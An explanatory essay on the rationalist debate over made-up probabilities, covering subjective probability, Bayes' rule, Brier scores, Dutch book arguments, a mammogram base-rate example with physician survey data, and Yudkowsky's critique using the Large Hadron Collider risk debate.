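# Made-up numbers and false precision: the rationalist dispute over guessed probabilities

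## Subjective probability and the habit of guessing numbers

A *made-up number* is a probability or quantity that comes from judgement, without data or a calculation to determine it. For example, someone with an ageing computer might say there is a 5% chance it will break this month, instead of saying only that it may break. The figure sounds like a measurement, but often the speaker has just thought for a moment and picked it.

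Writers in the *rationalist community*, the circle around the forum LessWrong, the blog Slate Star Codex (now Astral Codex Ten) and the Center for Applied Rationality, attach made-up numbers to many kinds of questions with little data. Defenders hold that a rough number carries more information than a vague word, and that other people can check it and reason with it. Critics reply that such numbers pull listeners' own estimates towards them, hide the chance that the whole argument is wrong, and have *false precision*, meaning more exactness or authority than their basis supports.

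The computer example comes from a class at the Center in which a student refused to name a figure because it would mean making one up. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander recounted the class on Slate Star Codex in 2013.

### Frequencies and degrees of belief

The student could draw on a respectable theory of probability. On the frequency view, a probability is a proportion. If 50 out of 1,000 laptops of the same model fail in a month, the probability of failure among those laptops is 5%, which anyone can check by counting.

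Defining probability as frequency causes trouble for events that happen only once. A coin tossed only once comes up heads in either all of its tosses or none of them, so its frequency of heads is 1 or 0 even if the coin is fair. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002, revised 2023) describes the 2020 presidential election and Kennedy's assassination as unrepeatable in a still stronger sense. Richard von Mises, a leading frequentist, accepted that the phrase "probability of death" has no meaning when applied to a single person. By that standard, there is no correct figure for this particular computer or for a war next year.

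A *subjective probability* is a number from 0 to 1 that expresses how strongly someone expects something, given what they know. People can assign one to an event even without a record of similar events. Two people with different information can assign different probabilities to the same election result without either having made a mistake.

Frank Ramsey, in the 1920s, and later Bruno de Finetti used betting to measure degrees of belief. Your degree of belief in an event is *p* if *p* is the price at which you would be equally willing to buy or sell a ticket that pays 1 if the event happens and nothing if it does not. In *Bayesian Mindset*, Holden Karnofsky gives the example of a ticket worth $100 if fully self-driving cars are commercially available by 2030. He would not pay $80 for it or sell it for $20, so his probability lies between 20% and 80%, and he thinks 50% would not be too crazy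 as a single figure. He says these numbers come almost entirely from intuition.

That example also exposes a weakness in de Finetti's definition, which requires a single price, while Karnofsky's buying and selling prices may fall anywhere within a 60-point range. Bets for money also work badly when the winner could not use the payout. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a man in Britain who bet on the world ending during the solar eclipse of August 1999. He stood to collect a million pounds if he was right, but he would probably have had no use for it. A bet on human extinction has the same problem, which matters for p(doom), a person's stated probability that AI will cause extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The usual fix is to ask what odds a person considers fair, whether or not they would place the bet.

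### Expected value, reference classes and Bayes' rule

People want these numbers mostly so that they can calculate expected values. The *expected value* of a choice is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. In Karnofsky's example, travel insurance costs $10 and would refund a $500 air fare. If he has a 1% chance of needing it, the insurance is worth 1% × $500 = $5, so he should not buy it.

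The exact figure matters little here. The insurance becomes worth buying at a probability of 2%, so a traveller who cannot tell 0.5% from 1.5% can still reasonably turn it down. A traveller whose guess could lie anywhere from 1% to 4% cannot decide from the guess alone, but at least knows which number to look up.

Looking up a frequency means choosing a *reference class*, the set of past cases used to estimate the frequency of a new one. A man who wonders whether he will live to 80 may also be a non-smoker and a philosophy professor with two vowels in his surname, and each of these groups presumably has a different survival rate. Philosophers usually raise this as an objection to the frequency view, but people who think in degrees of belief face the same problem. Someone who starts a guess about a laptop from past breakdowns still has to decide whether to count all laptops, laptops of the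 same make, or laptops whose owners carry them on bicycles.

*Bayes' rule* tells a reasoner how far to move a probability when new evidence comes in. The starting figure is the *prior* and the result is the *posterior*. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, explains it in *An Intuitive Explanation of Bayes's Theorem* with a barrel of plastic eggs. Of these, 40% contain pearls. Blue paint covers 30% of the eggs with pearls and 10% of the empty ones. You draw a blue egg. Eggs that are blue and hold a pearl make up 12% of the barrel (0.4 × 0.3), blue empty ones make up 6% (0.6 × 0.1), and so

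P(pearl, given blue) = 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.06) = 2/3, or about 67%.

The blue paint raises the probability that the egg holds a pearl from 40% to 67%. The result still depends on the starting probability. If only one egg in a thousand held a pearl, the same paint would raise the probability from 0.1% to only 0.3%.

Somebody could check the prior for the barrel by opening all the eggs and counting. For the computer or the war, the prior is a guess, and very often so are the figures for how well the evidence separates one case from the other. Yudkowsky jokes that one should never ask where priors come from, then answers seriously that a prior is true or false like any other claim and that people can compare it with reality. That is right for the eggs, but for questions like the computer or the war, people can only make the comparison afterwards, from outcomes.

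### Calibration and the Brier score

A forecaster is *calibrated* if stated probabilities match outcomes, so that about 20% of the things the forecaster calls 20% likely happen. Checking this takes many forecasts. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, sorted 85 rain forecasts by their stated probability. It rained 7% of the time when forecasters had put the chance below 20%, which is consistent with their forecasts, but only half the time when they had put it at 80% or more. The forecasts were informative, since higher probabilities did go with more rain, but the forecasters were badly overconfident when they gave high probabilities.

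Calibration alone does not make a forecast useful. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated and no help to anyone with a picnic to plan. Glenn Brier, who worked at the US Weather Bureau, wanted one score that would cover both faults. In the simple version, which the University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* sets out, an event counts as 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not. You subtract that from the forecast, square the difference, and average over all the forecasts:

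Brier score = average of (forecast − outcome)²

Lower is better. A forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. Somebody who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25 for ever. (Brier's own formula adds up the errors for "rain" and "no rain" separately, so it gives exactly double, on a scale from 0 to 2. It pays to check which version lies behind a published score.)

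Brier squared the difference because he worried that forecasters would put down whatever scored well instead of what they thought. He wrote that a forecaster who put down only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them would soon find he was fooling nobody but himself. Under the squared rule, you get the best expected score by reporting what you believe. Suppose you believe that rain is 80% likely. If you say 80%, your expected score is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. You expect a worse score if you say 90% (0.17), 100% (0.20) or 50% (0.25).

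His paper includes a worked example of ten forecasts, with rain on three of the ten occasions. The forecaster scored 0.19 on Brier's doubled scale, where lower is better. Saying "30%" every time would have scored 0.42, so the forecaster beat the base rate, though ten forecasts is a very small sample.

The score is of limited use in the dispute over made-up numbers because it can't show whether a single guess was sound. If the computer with a 5% chance of breaking does break, the forecast gets a very poor score of 0.90, but a forecaster whose 5% was exactly right will get that result one time in twenty. Only a long series of questions with known answers can distinguish bad luck from bad judgement.

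### The Dutch book argument

Some defenders of numerical belief make a more ambitious argument, which doesn't rely on outcomes. It is based on the *Dutch book*, a set of bets that guarantees a loss whatever happens. A supplement in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a simple example. Someone has a degree of belief of 0.51 that a statement is true and also 0.51 that it is false. For this person, $0.51 is a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if the statement is true, and also for a ticket that pays $1 if it is false. If a bookmaker sells them both tickets for $1.02, exactly one ticket will pay, so they are certain to lose $0.02.

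The general theorem is that if someone's betting odds break the rules of probability, some set of bets at those odds guarantees them a loss. John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved the converse in 1955, showing that if the odds obey the rules, no set of bets at those odds (with some restrictions, such as a finite number of bets) guarantees a loss. Ramsey and de Finetti had concluded that rational degrees of belief must behave like probabilities.

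This argument has gaps, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* covers many of them. A person with inconsistent odds can decline to bet. If the bookmaker takes the other side by mistake, the inconsistent person is certain to win. Two bets can also be acceptable separately but not together. For example, someone with $4 who needs $2 for the bus might risk $2 on either bet, but not $4 on both. The entry concludes that the argument does reveal a defect in how the person values options, given some idealised assumptions about how belief connects with choice. It does not follow that everyone with inconsistent beliefs is irrational, let alone that they will lose money.

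Even setting all of that aside, the conclusion is weaker than it may look, because it concerns only whether a person's numbers are consistent with each other. Giving the computer a 5% chance of breaking and a 95% chance of surviving is consistent, and so is giving it 60% and 40%. Somebody could even be certain that a particular sentence rules the universe and still be consistent. The theorem also doesn't require people to write numbers down. Karnofsky makes this point about all such results, which imply at most that a rational person acts *as if* weighing probabilities and values. He compares this to eating, since most people eat something like a set number of calories a day but hardly any of them count calories.

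### Where the habit came from

The habit of giving percentages for everyday beliefs is more recent than Ramsey and de Finetti, and it has several roots. Between 2006 and 2009 Yudkowsky wrote the *Sequences*, a long series of blog posts on cognitive bias and on Bayes' rule as the standard for changing one's mind. They became the founding texts of LessWrong, which opened in 2009 and whose stated purpose is to perfect the art of human rationality. The Center for Applied Rationality, which began in Berkeley in 2012, turned much of this into workshops where students practise putting numbers on hunches.

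Each year Alexander published a list of predictions with a probability beside each, and at the end of the year he scored them and graphed his calibration. Econlib (2017), an economics site, linked admiringly to his results for 2014, 2015 and 2016, though one reader there remarked that he seemed only to be learning to make fewer predictions. Forecasting contests apply the same method to more people. Entrants assign probabilities to questions that will have a clear answer by some date, and the organisers score the forecasts.

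Charity evaluation also encouraged the habit of guessing numbers, because a donor choosing between programmes that do different kinds of good has to compare them somehow. Comparing them by expected value requires probabilities and a common unit, even where no study provides either. The effective altruism movement, which tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good and overlaps heavily with the rationalists, makes many such comparisons. Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, calls putting values on very different outcomes the least practical part of the method. He still thinks the guesswork can be worth the effort for donation recommendations and government policy.

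### Modelling, forming and publishing

People who argue about made-up numbers often run together three claims that can stand or fall separately.

One claim, about *modelling*, is that degrees of belief can be represented as probabilities and should obey the laws of probability. The Dutch book argument bears on this claim but not on the other two.

Another claim, about *forming* numbers, is that a person facing an uncertain question should produce a figure, if only in private, and reason with it. Yudkowsky accepted the modelling claim but balked at this one in *When (Not) to Use Probabilities*, a 2008 essay from the *Sequences*. He wrote that the laws of probability govern a baseball player's guess about where the ball will land, but that a player who tried to calculate with them would drop it. He added that accurate maps of a territory must agree with one another, but that agreement doesn't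 guarantee accuracy. Karnofsky is friendlier to the practice, but he would not go through the full exercise for most decisions, only for important ones with a fairly clear goal.

The last claim, about *publishing*, is that people should state their numbers to others. A person can put the computer's chance of failing at 5%, buy a backup drive because of that estimate, and tell a friend only that the machine will probably last the month. How the friend would interpret the number is a separate question from whether it helped the person who guessed it. One reader of Alexander's 2013 post objected that numbers can mislead listeners. This reader would take "a fairly small chance" of a breakdown to mean that the speaker had not looked into it, but would take "a 0.05 probability" to mean that the figure came from a technical manual or some kind of expert. Another reader rejected this objection because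 anyone who got the figure from a manual could say so. A further reply in the same thread defended made-up numbers but agreed that speakers need to label them clearly as made up.

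## The case for made-up numbers

The student who would not put a number on a computer failure also struggled with an easier question. When the instructor asked whether a sandwich was probably poisoned or probably not, the student asked which sandwich. Alexander recounted the class from memory in a 2013 Slate Star Codex essay, where he also defended a number of his own. He had spent the previous week working on a scale that rated life in North Korea as 37% as good as life in the First World. He did not think the figure was objectively correct, but he thought it was worth having.

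### Some information or none

The instructor told the student that a 1% chance of a breakdown is very different from a 99% chance. Alexander adds that even a badly wrong guess can reflect some knowledge. Suppose somebody guesses that a new kind of computer, with no repair records, has a 5% chance of breaking down each month, and the true figure is 20%. The guess is off by a factor of four, but it still reflects the fact that computers seldom break in a given month, and it beats a number drawn at random between 0 and 100. On the Brier score, a forecast of 5% does about 0.02 worse on average than the correct 20%, while the random number does about 0.17 worse.

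That is a very low standard, because nobody was proposing to draw numbers at random. One reader pointed out that the student already had some information, the ordinary belief that a breakdown was "not likely", and asked why "point oh five" should beat it. Alexander had anticipated this objection. He wrote that serious opponents accept that made-up numbers beat nothing at all, but deny that they beat ordinary intuition. To answer them, he needed a case where intuition goes so wrong that a guess, put through correct arithmetic, does better.

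### The mammogram calculation

He chose a well-known puzzle about breast cancer screening. *Natural frequency trees improve diagnostic efficiency in Bayesian reasoning* (Binder, Krauss and colleagues, 2021) sets out the puzzle and its solution. Of the women who come for screening, 1% have breast cancer. A mammogram detects 80% of the cancers and gives a false alarm for 9.6% of the women without cancer. If a woman gets a positive result, how likely is she to have cancer?

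Picture 10,000 women. Cancer affects 100 of them, and 80 of those test positive. Of the other 9,900, about 950 test positive too. So 80 of the 1,030 women with positive results have cancer:

80 / (80 + 950) ≈ 7.8%

In earlier studies, most physicians put the chance that a patient who tests positive has the disease at 70% to 80%. Yudkowsky explains on Read the Sequences that people usually go wrong by taking the test's 80% detection rate as the answer and ignoring how rare the disease is.

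In Alexander's version, a doctor's internet connection is down and she can't remember how common breast cancer is. She still knows how accurate the test is, so she makes up a prevalence and calculates:

chance of cancer = 0.8 × prevalence / (0.8 × prevalence + 0.096 × (1 − prevalence))

| Prevalence she guesses | Her answer after a positive mammogram |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% |
| 1% (correct) | 7.8% |
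| 3% | 20% |
| 10% | 48% |
| No guess, gut feeling only | about 80% |

Every wrong guess in the table gives a result closer to the truth than the gut answer. To do as badly as the gut answer, a doctor would have to think that about 32% of the women who come for screening have breast cancer, and one who knows roughly how rare the disease is won't.

Measured as a ratio, the lowest guess is only slightly closer to the right number than the highest, since 0.8% is about nine times too low and 80% is about ten times too high. Being closer also doesn't guarantee a better decision. A doctor who believes 0.8% might send a woman home when she should have more tests, while one who believes 80% will order the tests and frighten her.

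Alexander says his argument works only if the doctor's guess is off by less than a factor of ten. He also assumes that she gets the arithmetic right. Binder and colleagues gave puzzles of this kind to 111 medical students, with pocket calculators and no time limit. Only 6% of answers were correct when the students read the problem as percentages in a text, compared with 60% when they saw the same information as a tree diagram with numbers of people. A doctor who wants to follow Alexander's advice should probably imagine a group of women and count how many fall into each category, instead of multiplying percentages.

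### What happens with real doctors' guesses

Whether doctors meet the factor-of-ten condition is something researchers can check. Morgan, Pineles and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*, surveyed 553 American doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. One of their cases was a 45-year-old woman with no symptoms and no particular risk of breast cancer. The respondents estimated her chance of having it before a mammogram and again after a positive one. These are the median answers:

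| Respondents | Guess before the test | Gut answer after a positive test | Calculated from their own guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attending physicians (fully trained) | 2% | 50% | 21–40% |
| Residents (in training) | 5% | 60% | 41–63% |
| Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | 10% | 60% | 59–79% |
| Scientific evidence | 0.2–0.3% | 3–9% | |

The last column, which is not in the study, applies a positive mammogram to each group's median guess. Morgan and colleagues give a range for the strength of that evidence, in which a positive result multiplies the odds of cancer by between 13 and 33. A guess of 2% means odds of 2 to 98. Multiplying by 13 gives odds of 26 to 98, or a probability of 21%.

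So the method clearly helps the attending physicians, whose guess was seven to ten times too high. It helps the residents somewhat, or not at all, depending on how strong the test is. For the nurse practitioners and physician assistants, whose guess was at least thirty times too high, it doesn't help and probably does harm.

Ataç, Küçükali and colleagues (2024) found worse results when they interviewed 414 family physicians in Istanbul for *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results*. The physicians' median guess for the probability of breast cancer was 10% before a mammogram. After a positive result, their gut answer was 50%, while the evidence supported 2.5% to 8.7%. Calculating from their initial guess would have raised their answer to roughly 60% or more, further from the truth. They guessed that the prevalence of cervical cancer was 5%, 500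 times the 0.01% supported by the evidence.

Intuition still did terribly in both surveys. When Morgan and colleagues supplied every number needed for a question about a made-up disease, the median answer was 95% and the correct one was 2%. People who don't know how common a disease is may also not know how badly they are guessing, in which case they can't tell whether they meet Alexander's condition. Writing the guess down at least gives them something to look up. A doctor who writes that one in ten healthy 45-year-old women has breast cancer can check that figure in a minute once the internet is back.

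In other cases, calculation can add little to intuition. The Istanbul physicians put the chance of COVID-19 after a positive test at 99%, and the evidence-based figure was about 95%. Ataç and colleagues credit the health ministry's up-to-date information. But the same physicians put the chance after a negative test at 50%, when the evidence-based figure was 0.04%. Alexander himself says intuition is likely to be good in situations that people evolved to handle or have met many times with a chance to learn.

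The method can also fail when it needs many guesses. One reader of the 2013 essay warned that inventing ten or twenty numbers and multiplying them could give a worse result than a direct hunch. Ten guesses that are each twice too high produce an answer about a thousand times too high. If the errors are randomly high or low, they partly cancel, but the result is still typically off by a factor of about nine. The mammogram doctor had to invent only one number, so errors could not compound in this way. Yudkowsky's 2008 essay had given nearly the opposite advice to the 2013 essay, saying that people should mostly not invent numbers without a numerical method.

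The mammogram argument supports using made-up numbers only in private. Alexander made this point in the comments under his essay, where he wrote that a doctor who presents a made-up prevalence to a patient as established is claiming knowledge she doesn't have. A reader nearing the age for screening was "not heartened" to learn that medical decisions might rest on made-up numbers. The doctor can use the guess to correct her own overreaction, and then tell the patient that most positive mammograms are false alarms, which is true at any plausible prevalence.

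### Birds, wars and Pascal's Mugging

Numbers can also expose inconsistency. Alexander cites an experiment in which people would pay about the same amount to save 2,000 birds as to save 200,000, an error known as *scope insensitivity*. If the amount were $50, they would value each bird at 2.5 cents in the first case and 0.025 cents in the second, and few people would stand by both figures after writing them down.

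One reader asked whether the same people had answered both questions. If separate groups had answered, asking each group to state value in birds might have produced figures as arbitrary as the dollar amounts. Another reader suggested that people were naming what they would give to that general sort of problem, whatever its size, which may not be a bad way to respond to endless appeals. Both comments suggest that the protection comes from comparing two cases on the same scale, and a single made-up number doesn't provide that comparison.

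Alexander's political example has a similar catch. Some people approve of a war under a Republican president and are horrified by the same war under a Democrat. He thinks this would be harder if they had to put a number on the suffering war causes before they knew what the question would be. The number has to come first, because a partisan who already knows which president is in office can choose one that suits their side. A private note made beforehand is enough for an honest person, but publishing the number also lets other people notice if it changes after the election.

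He doesn't want calculation to replace intuition, though. He says it is easy to argue yourself into giving everything you own to a crazy cult, and that gut feeling is good at preventing this. The problem is called *Pascal's Mugging*. If a stranger promises to save a billion lives in exchange for your wallet, and you put the chance that he is honest at one in a million, the expected value is a thousand lives. At one in a trillion, it is a thousandth of a life. The decision depends on the difference between those two probabilities, which nobody has any feel for.

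People guess tiny probabilities both too low and too high. The journalist Dylan Matthews suggested that a person might have only a 10⁻⁶⁷ chance of affecting the risk from AI. In a 2015 post on Slate Star Codex, Alexander called this stupendously overconfident. By his reckoning, it was far less likely than being hit in a given second by a tornado, a meteor and a terrorist bomb together while also winning the lottery twice in a row. Karnofsky describes the opposite habit, which he calls "modesty probabilities". People who find something almost impossible say 1% or even 10% because they don't trust themselves to go lower. If the stakes are large enough, that 1% can dominate the calculation.

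Alexander's solution is to do the calculation and take it into account, even if the final decision has to be made by intuition. One reader thought he had in effect written two essays, one telling people to calculate instead of trusting their gut and another telling them to calculate and then compare the result with their gut, and that most objectors had addressed only the first. The second is much easier to defend, because a calculation that is often wrong can still be useful if it is wrong in different cases from intuition.

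### Sensitivity analysis

In the most practical response to the 2013 essay, a reader said that anyone who makes up numbers has a duty to do a *sensitivity analysis*, which tests how far the conclusion depends on those numbers. Another reader suggested a quick version, making the numbers up more than once and not relying on them if the answer changes too much.

Suppose a one-year warranty on the computer costs $60 and would cover a $400 repair. At a 5% chance of failure a month, the chance of at least one failure in the year is 1 − 0.95¹² = 46%, so the warranty is worth about $184 and is a bargain. Alexander allowed that such a guess might be off by a factor of four. If the true figure is 20% a month, the warranty is worth about $370 and is still a bargain. If the true figure is 1.25% a month, the yearly chance is 14%, the warranty is worth $56, and buying it is a small mistake. The guess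 therefore leads to the wrong decision only if it is far too high.

The reader who asked for the analysis preferred to work backwards from the chance of failure that would justify the price. Here it is 15% a year, or about 1.3% a month. Judging whether a computer's risk is above or below that is easier than producing a figure from nothing. Sometimes you can't tell, and then it doesn't much matter which option you choose.

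He then argued that the customer can decline the warranty without any probabilities, because the manufacturer knows far better than the customer how often its computers fail and won't sell the warranty at a loss. Somebody replied that buying it might still be sensible for a customer who would have to put a $400 repair on a credit card. The price also suggests that the guess of 5% a month was much too high, since a seller who makes money at $60 presumably expects fewer than 15% of buyers to need the repair. Someone who had never written down the 5% would not have noticed that it conflicted with the price.

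Readers disagreed about whether to require a sensitivity analysis. One feared that requiring it would discourage people from using numbers at all, and proposed a milder warning against surprising conclusions that rest on probabilities below one in ten thousand. The first reader worried that students would go home believing an advanced rationality class had said it was fine to invent numbers when arguing with people who are wrong. Alexander agreed that the analysis was better than none, and thought it should test whether the arbitrariness of the guess exceeded the expected error of intuition.

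Someone making a private decision can try two or three values in a minute. In advice to other people, the break-even point is often more useful than the guess itself. A friend who knows more about computers can use their own figure if the advice is "Worth it if you think the chance of failure is above 1.3% a month."

### A finer vocabulary

Alexander's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (Astral Codex Ten, 2024) describes a hypothetical team of experts who study whether humans can land on Mars by 2050. They find many problems, weigh them without a formal model, and report that a landing is "very unlikely". But reaching Pluto by 2050 is also very unlikely, and so is reaching the Andromeda galaxy, which would need new laws of physics. The team could distinguish these cases by inventing more phrases, such as "extraordinarily unlikely bordering on impossible", but would then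 have to make sure that everybody understood the phrases the same way.

Percentages already provide a hundred levels in a fixed order. A space agency might want to respond differently to a 5% chance and a 25% chance, but it can't tell them apart if a report describes both as "unlikely". Unlike the mammogram calculation, this is an argument for publishing the numbers, since a person thinking alone doesn't need to agree on vocabulary with anyone.

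How much listeners gain from a numerical probability depends on how finely the speaker can distinguish between levels of likelihood. An expert who would say 5% on Monday and 15% on Thursday can't really distinguish a hundred levels, although listeners can still infer from a shaky 5% that the expert's estimate isn't 60%. Alexander answers the charge of false precision by citing the track records of practised forecasters, but those records don't necessarily show that other people can be as precise.

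He replies separately to listeners who take a percentage as a sign of expertise. He argues, using three very different coins as an example, that a probability gives only the balance between the possible outcomes. Anyone who wants to know how much work went into it, he says, can ask. Colleagues in a meeting can do that, but people who read the number in a headline mostly can't, so whoever publishes it would do well to include that information.

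### The output of reasoning

In the 2024 essay, Alexander also answers a complaint that people use probabilities as a substitute for reasoning. He sees a probability as the output of reasoning, whether that took hundreds of hours with models or two seconds of thought. Someone who adds "maybe 1%" to "I don't know, seems unlikely" is not claiming to have more evidence.

Alexander uses AI catastrophe to show how informal reasoning can produce a number. Past technologies have not destroyed the world, which argues for a low starting figure. But AI seems more likely to do so than most technologies, so counting past cases alone would put the figure too low. A person weighs such considerations and arrives at a number, and Alexander sees no reason to replace it with a vague word. He grants that people should hold such an estimate less firmly than one about a Mars landing.

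The dispute gets sharper when someone quotes another person's number. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has put the chance of a global catastrophe from AI at 20%, and people with detailed arguments for a lower figure resent being answered with his estimate. Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten compares this to telling a climate sceptic that climatologists believe in global warming. He says such a reply points to people who have arguments, though it isn't one itself, and anyone who wants Bengio's arguments can read his papers.

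The comparison makes the 20% look better supported than it is. Climatologists agree as a profession and have many measurements to support them, while Bengio's figure is one expert's judgement on a question where other experts differ. Still, a listener can learn from the number that someone who has studied the danger takes it seriously.

*Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology*, part of a written exchange between a machine-learning researcher and a correspondent named Mauricio, contains a parody of this use of numbers. The philosopher Toby Ord had started from an overall expert view that AI has about a one in two chance of outperforming humans at almost every task within the coming century. In the parody, a rival expert answers that the chance is 0.00001%. Then a third, shouting from the audience, puts it at more than a thousand times one half, which is impossible for a probability.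 The researcher argues that nobody learns anything from such an exchange, because numbers have replaced arguments.

That criticism is unfair to Ord, who was reporting a field's view rather than a private feeling, but it applies to anyone who answers an argument with only a number. If a probability comes from reasoning, publishing the number alone leaves out the part that others could correct.

The same exchange covers an older argument of Alexander's, that people can't avoid probability judgements even when they have no model. In his example, a president learns that an alien spacecraft will land within a day. He alerts the army but not the banana plantations, and Alexander says this implies that he thinks an attack is more likely than a request for bananas. The researcher replies that the president just thinks of options and criticises them, and drops the banana plan because it would accomplish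 nothing. But the plan would accomplish nothing because the aliens are unlikely to want bananas, so Alexander seems right that the president is judging likelihood. However, the president only has to judge that one thing is more likely than another, and he doesn't need a percentage to do that.

### The "Bayesian mindset"

Karnofsky calls the habit of writing down best-guess probabilities and values and using them to make decisions the "Bayesian mindset". He is most interested in how it can show what a disagreement is about. He quotes a US House of Representatives debate on a spending bill, in which a Democrat talks about families in need and a Republican talks about the wages of future generations. A listener can't tell whether they disagree about what the bill will do or about whose welfare matters more.

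Karnofsky would like each side in a political debate to say what it expects to observe, how likely that is, and how much it cares about the outcome. Someone might say that unemployment has a 50% chance of falling by at least a percentage point within a year if a bill passes, and a 20% chance if it doesn't. An opponent who accepts both figures and still votes against the bill has to defend a difference in values, while one who disputes the figures has made a prediction. After enough predictions, people can see who tends to be right.

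This requires the two sides to state their numbers, at least to each other. It works best for predictions that are settled soon. A claim about the wages of future generations may take decades to settle, and by then a politician who gave insincere probabilities will have retired. Two people can also agree on every figure they wrote down and still disagree about an outcome neither of them listed.

Karnofsky wants to apply the same discipline to arguments with himself. He often can't tell whether a belief comes from evidence, wishful thinking or a wish to fit in. If he records what he expects, even just in a notebook, he can see over time which of his impulses predict well and learn to rely on those. He says that, as a lasting result of doing this for years, he almost never rules out a possibility that somebody else is arguing for, and he never plans entirely around the outcome he thinks most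 likely.

His worked example is also a private decision, whether to visit two friends indoors in February 2021. He put the chance of catching COVID-19 there at 1 in 2,000. He guessed that an infection carried a 1 in 500 chance of losing fifty years of life, a 10% chance of something as bad as losing a year, and a 50% chance of losing two weeks. The expected losses are about 36, 36 and 7 days, or about 80 days in all. Divided by 2,000, that is about one hour, so he should go if the visit was worth an hour of his life. Doubling the risk of death raises the expected loss only to about an hour and twenty-five minutes. The decision about a much-missed friend would be the same, even if several of the guesses were poor.

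Karnofsky also admits that the method misses things. Suppose a manager lists probabilities and values in favour of giving an employee two bosses. A colleague has no numbers, but objects that successful organisations don't usually work that way and that something will go wrong, though they can't say what. Karnofsky thinks that he and others have sometimes given too little weight to people like the colleague. He is still enthusiastic about the Bayesian mindset, but describes it as an early-stage idea with little evidence behind it and a thin track record.

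## The case against numbers without a method

Five years before Alexander's essay, Yudkowsky argued against made-up probabilities in *When (Not) to Use Probabilities*, which Read the Sequences reprints. He fully accepts the Dutch book argument, even in his example of a baseball player. He still wants the player to watch the ball, because catching it matters more than being consistent.

One reader described how fielders catch a ball by moving so that it stays in the same apparent direction, which brings them to where it comes down. The rule contains no probabilities, and the reader doubted that probability theory could explain why it works. Yudkowsky's position can accommodate this, since he allows that a wordless skill may meet the standard set by the laws of probability better than a calculation would.

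For harder questions, his advice is "Numbers should come from numbers." He welcomes probabilities that somebody has counted or calculated, and thinks almost any numerical basis beats a vague feeling. He objects to taking a feeling, calling it "one in a thousand", putting that into a formula and believing the result. Saying "one in a thousand" does not make the event happen about one time in a thousand. The claim is also very hard to check, because even a perfectly calibrated person who made a thousand independent statements of that kind would have a 37% chance of seeing none of the events happen.

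He does see some use in the translation. It can expose a *conjunction fallacy*, which is judging two things together more likely than one of them alone, and other inconsistencies, though it may not show how to fix them.

### One in a thousand, twice

The essay's main example is the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator at CERN, near Geneva. Before it started up, some people feared that its collisions might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Physicists had published several different arguments that this could not happen.

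A speaker at the Global Catastrophic Risks Conference in Oxford replied that the physicists might be wrong. The speaker put the chance of an error in their theory, model or calculations at 1 in 1,000 or more, and the chance that the collider would destroy the world if there were such an error at 1 in 1,000 or more. Multiplying the two gives a chance of at least one in a million. With 6.5 billion people alive, the expected loss is at least 6,500 lives, not counting future generations.

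Yudkowsky would have accepted the argument in words, that the papers may contain a mistake and nobody knows what happens if they do. He objected to the numbers because he thought they gave an air of authority to very shaky reasoning. He also thought they kept attention on the collider, when people should have been asking what would follow from treating other experiments the same way. Finally, they created the illusion that a new physics paper could lower the probabilities and change the decision. He thought no paper could do that, because "the analysis might be wrong" applies to every analysis. He found the most disingenuous part of the talk to be the suggestion that a bit more work would make it safe to switch on the collider.

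He proposed debating a general rule instead, namely whether people should ban physics experiments whenever they can't be absolutely certain of the safety arguments. He expected this question to bring more historical cases and more of the consequences to mind.

That is good advice, but it runs into the reference class problem, because the answer depends largely on which class someone chooses. "Physics experiments" is an enormous class, and almost all of its members are harmless. "Experiments whose own scientists have had to publish a paper on whether they will destroy the Earth" is a tiny class, and a rule against those would block far fewer experiments than a rule against physics experiments in general.

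Michelangelo Mangano, who considered the collider safe and co-wrote the main study of its black hole risk, also gave a number. He spoke at the same conference of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). The study itself gave no probability, only the conclusion that there was no risk of any significance. *Judicial Review* objects that when a stated risk is this low, the chance that the estimate is wrong is much larger. Suppose the chance of a mistake were one in a trillion, and the chance of disaster after a mistake were also one in a trillion. The product would be 10⁻²⁴, which is still 10¹⁶ times Mangano's figure. Yudkowsky's complaint that "one in a million" carries false authority, if it is fair, applies even more strongly to 10⁻⁴⁰.

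### The published argument

Yudkowsky doesn't name the speaker, but the conference abstracts include *Probing the Improbable*, by Hillerbrand, Ord and Sandberg, with the collider as its test case. In the paper that followed, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) call the catastrophe X, and write A for the claim that the safety argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

where P(X|A) means the probability of X if A is true. A safety report supplies only P(X|A). Readers want P(X), which also depends on *model uncertainty*, the chance that the reasoning behind an estimate is wrong or leaves out something important. (Ord and colleagues use the phrase more narrowly, and sort errors into those of theory, model and calculation.)

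Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion, and the two unknown terms are each one in a thousand. Then

P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶

The risk is about a thousand times the report's estimate, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the report is wrong. The correction hardly matters for larger risks, where it might turn 10% into 10.001%.

The paper's two figures of one in a thousand belong to this invented report. For the collider, Ord and colleagues work backwards, much as Alexander's reader did with the warranty. If society would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths and 6.5 billion people are at risk, the probability of disaster must stay below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if the safety argument has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious flaw, the chance of disaster given such a flaw must be below 0.15% to meet that limit. They thought nobody had given a good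 reason to put it that low.

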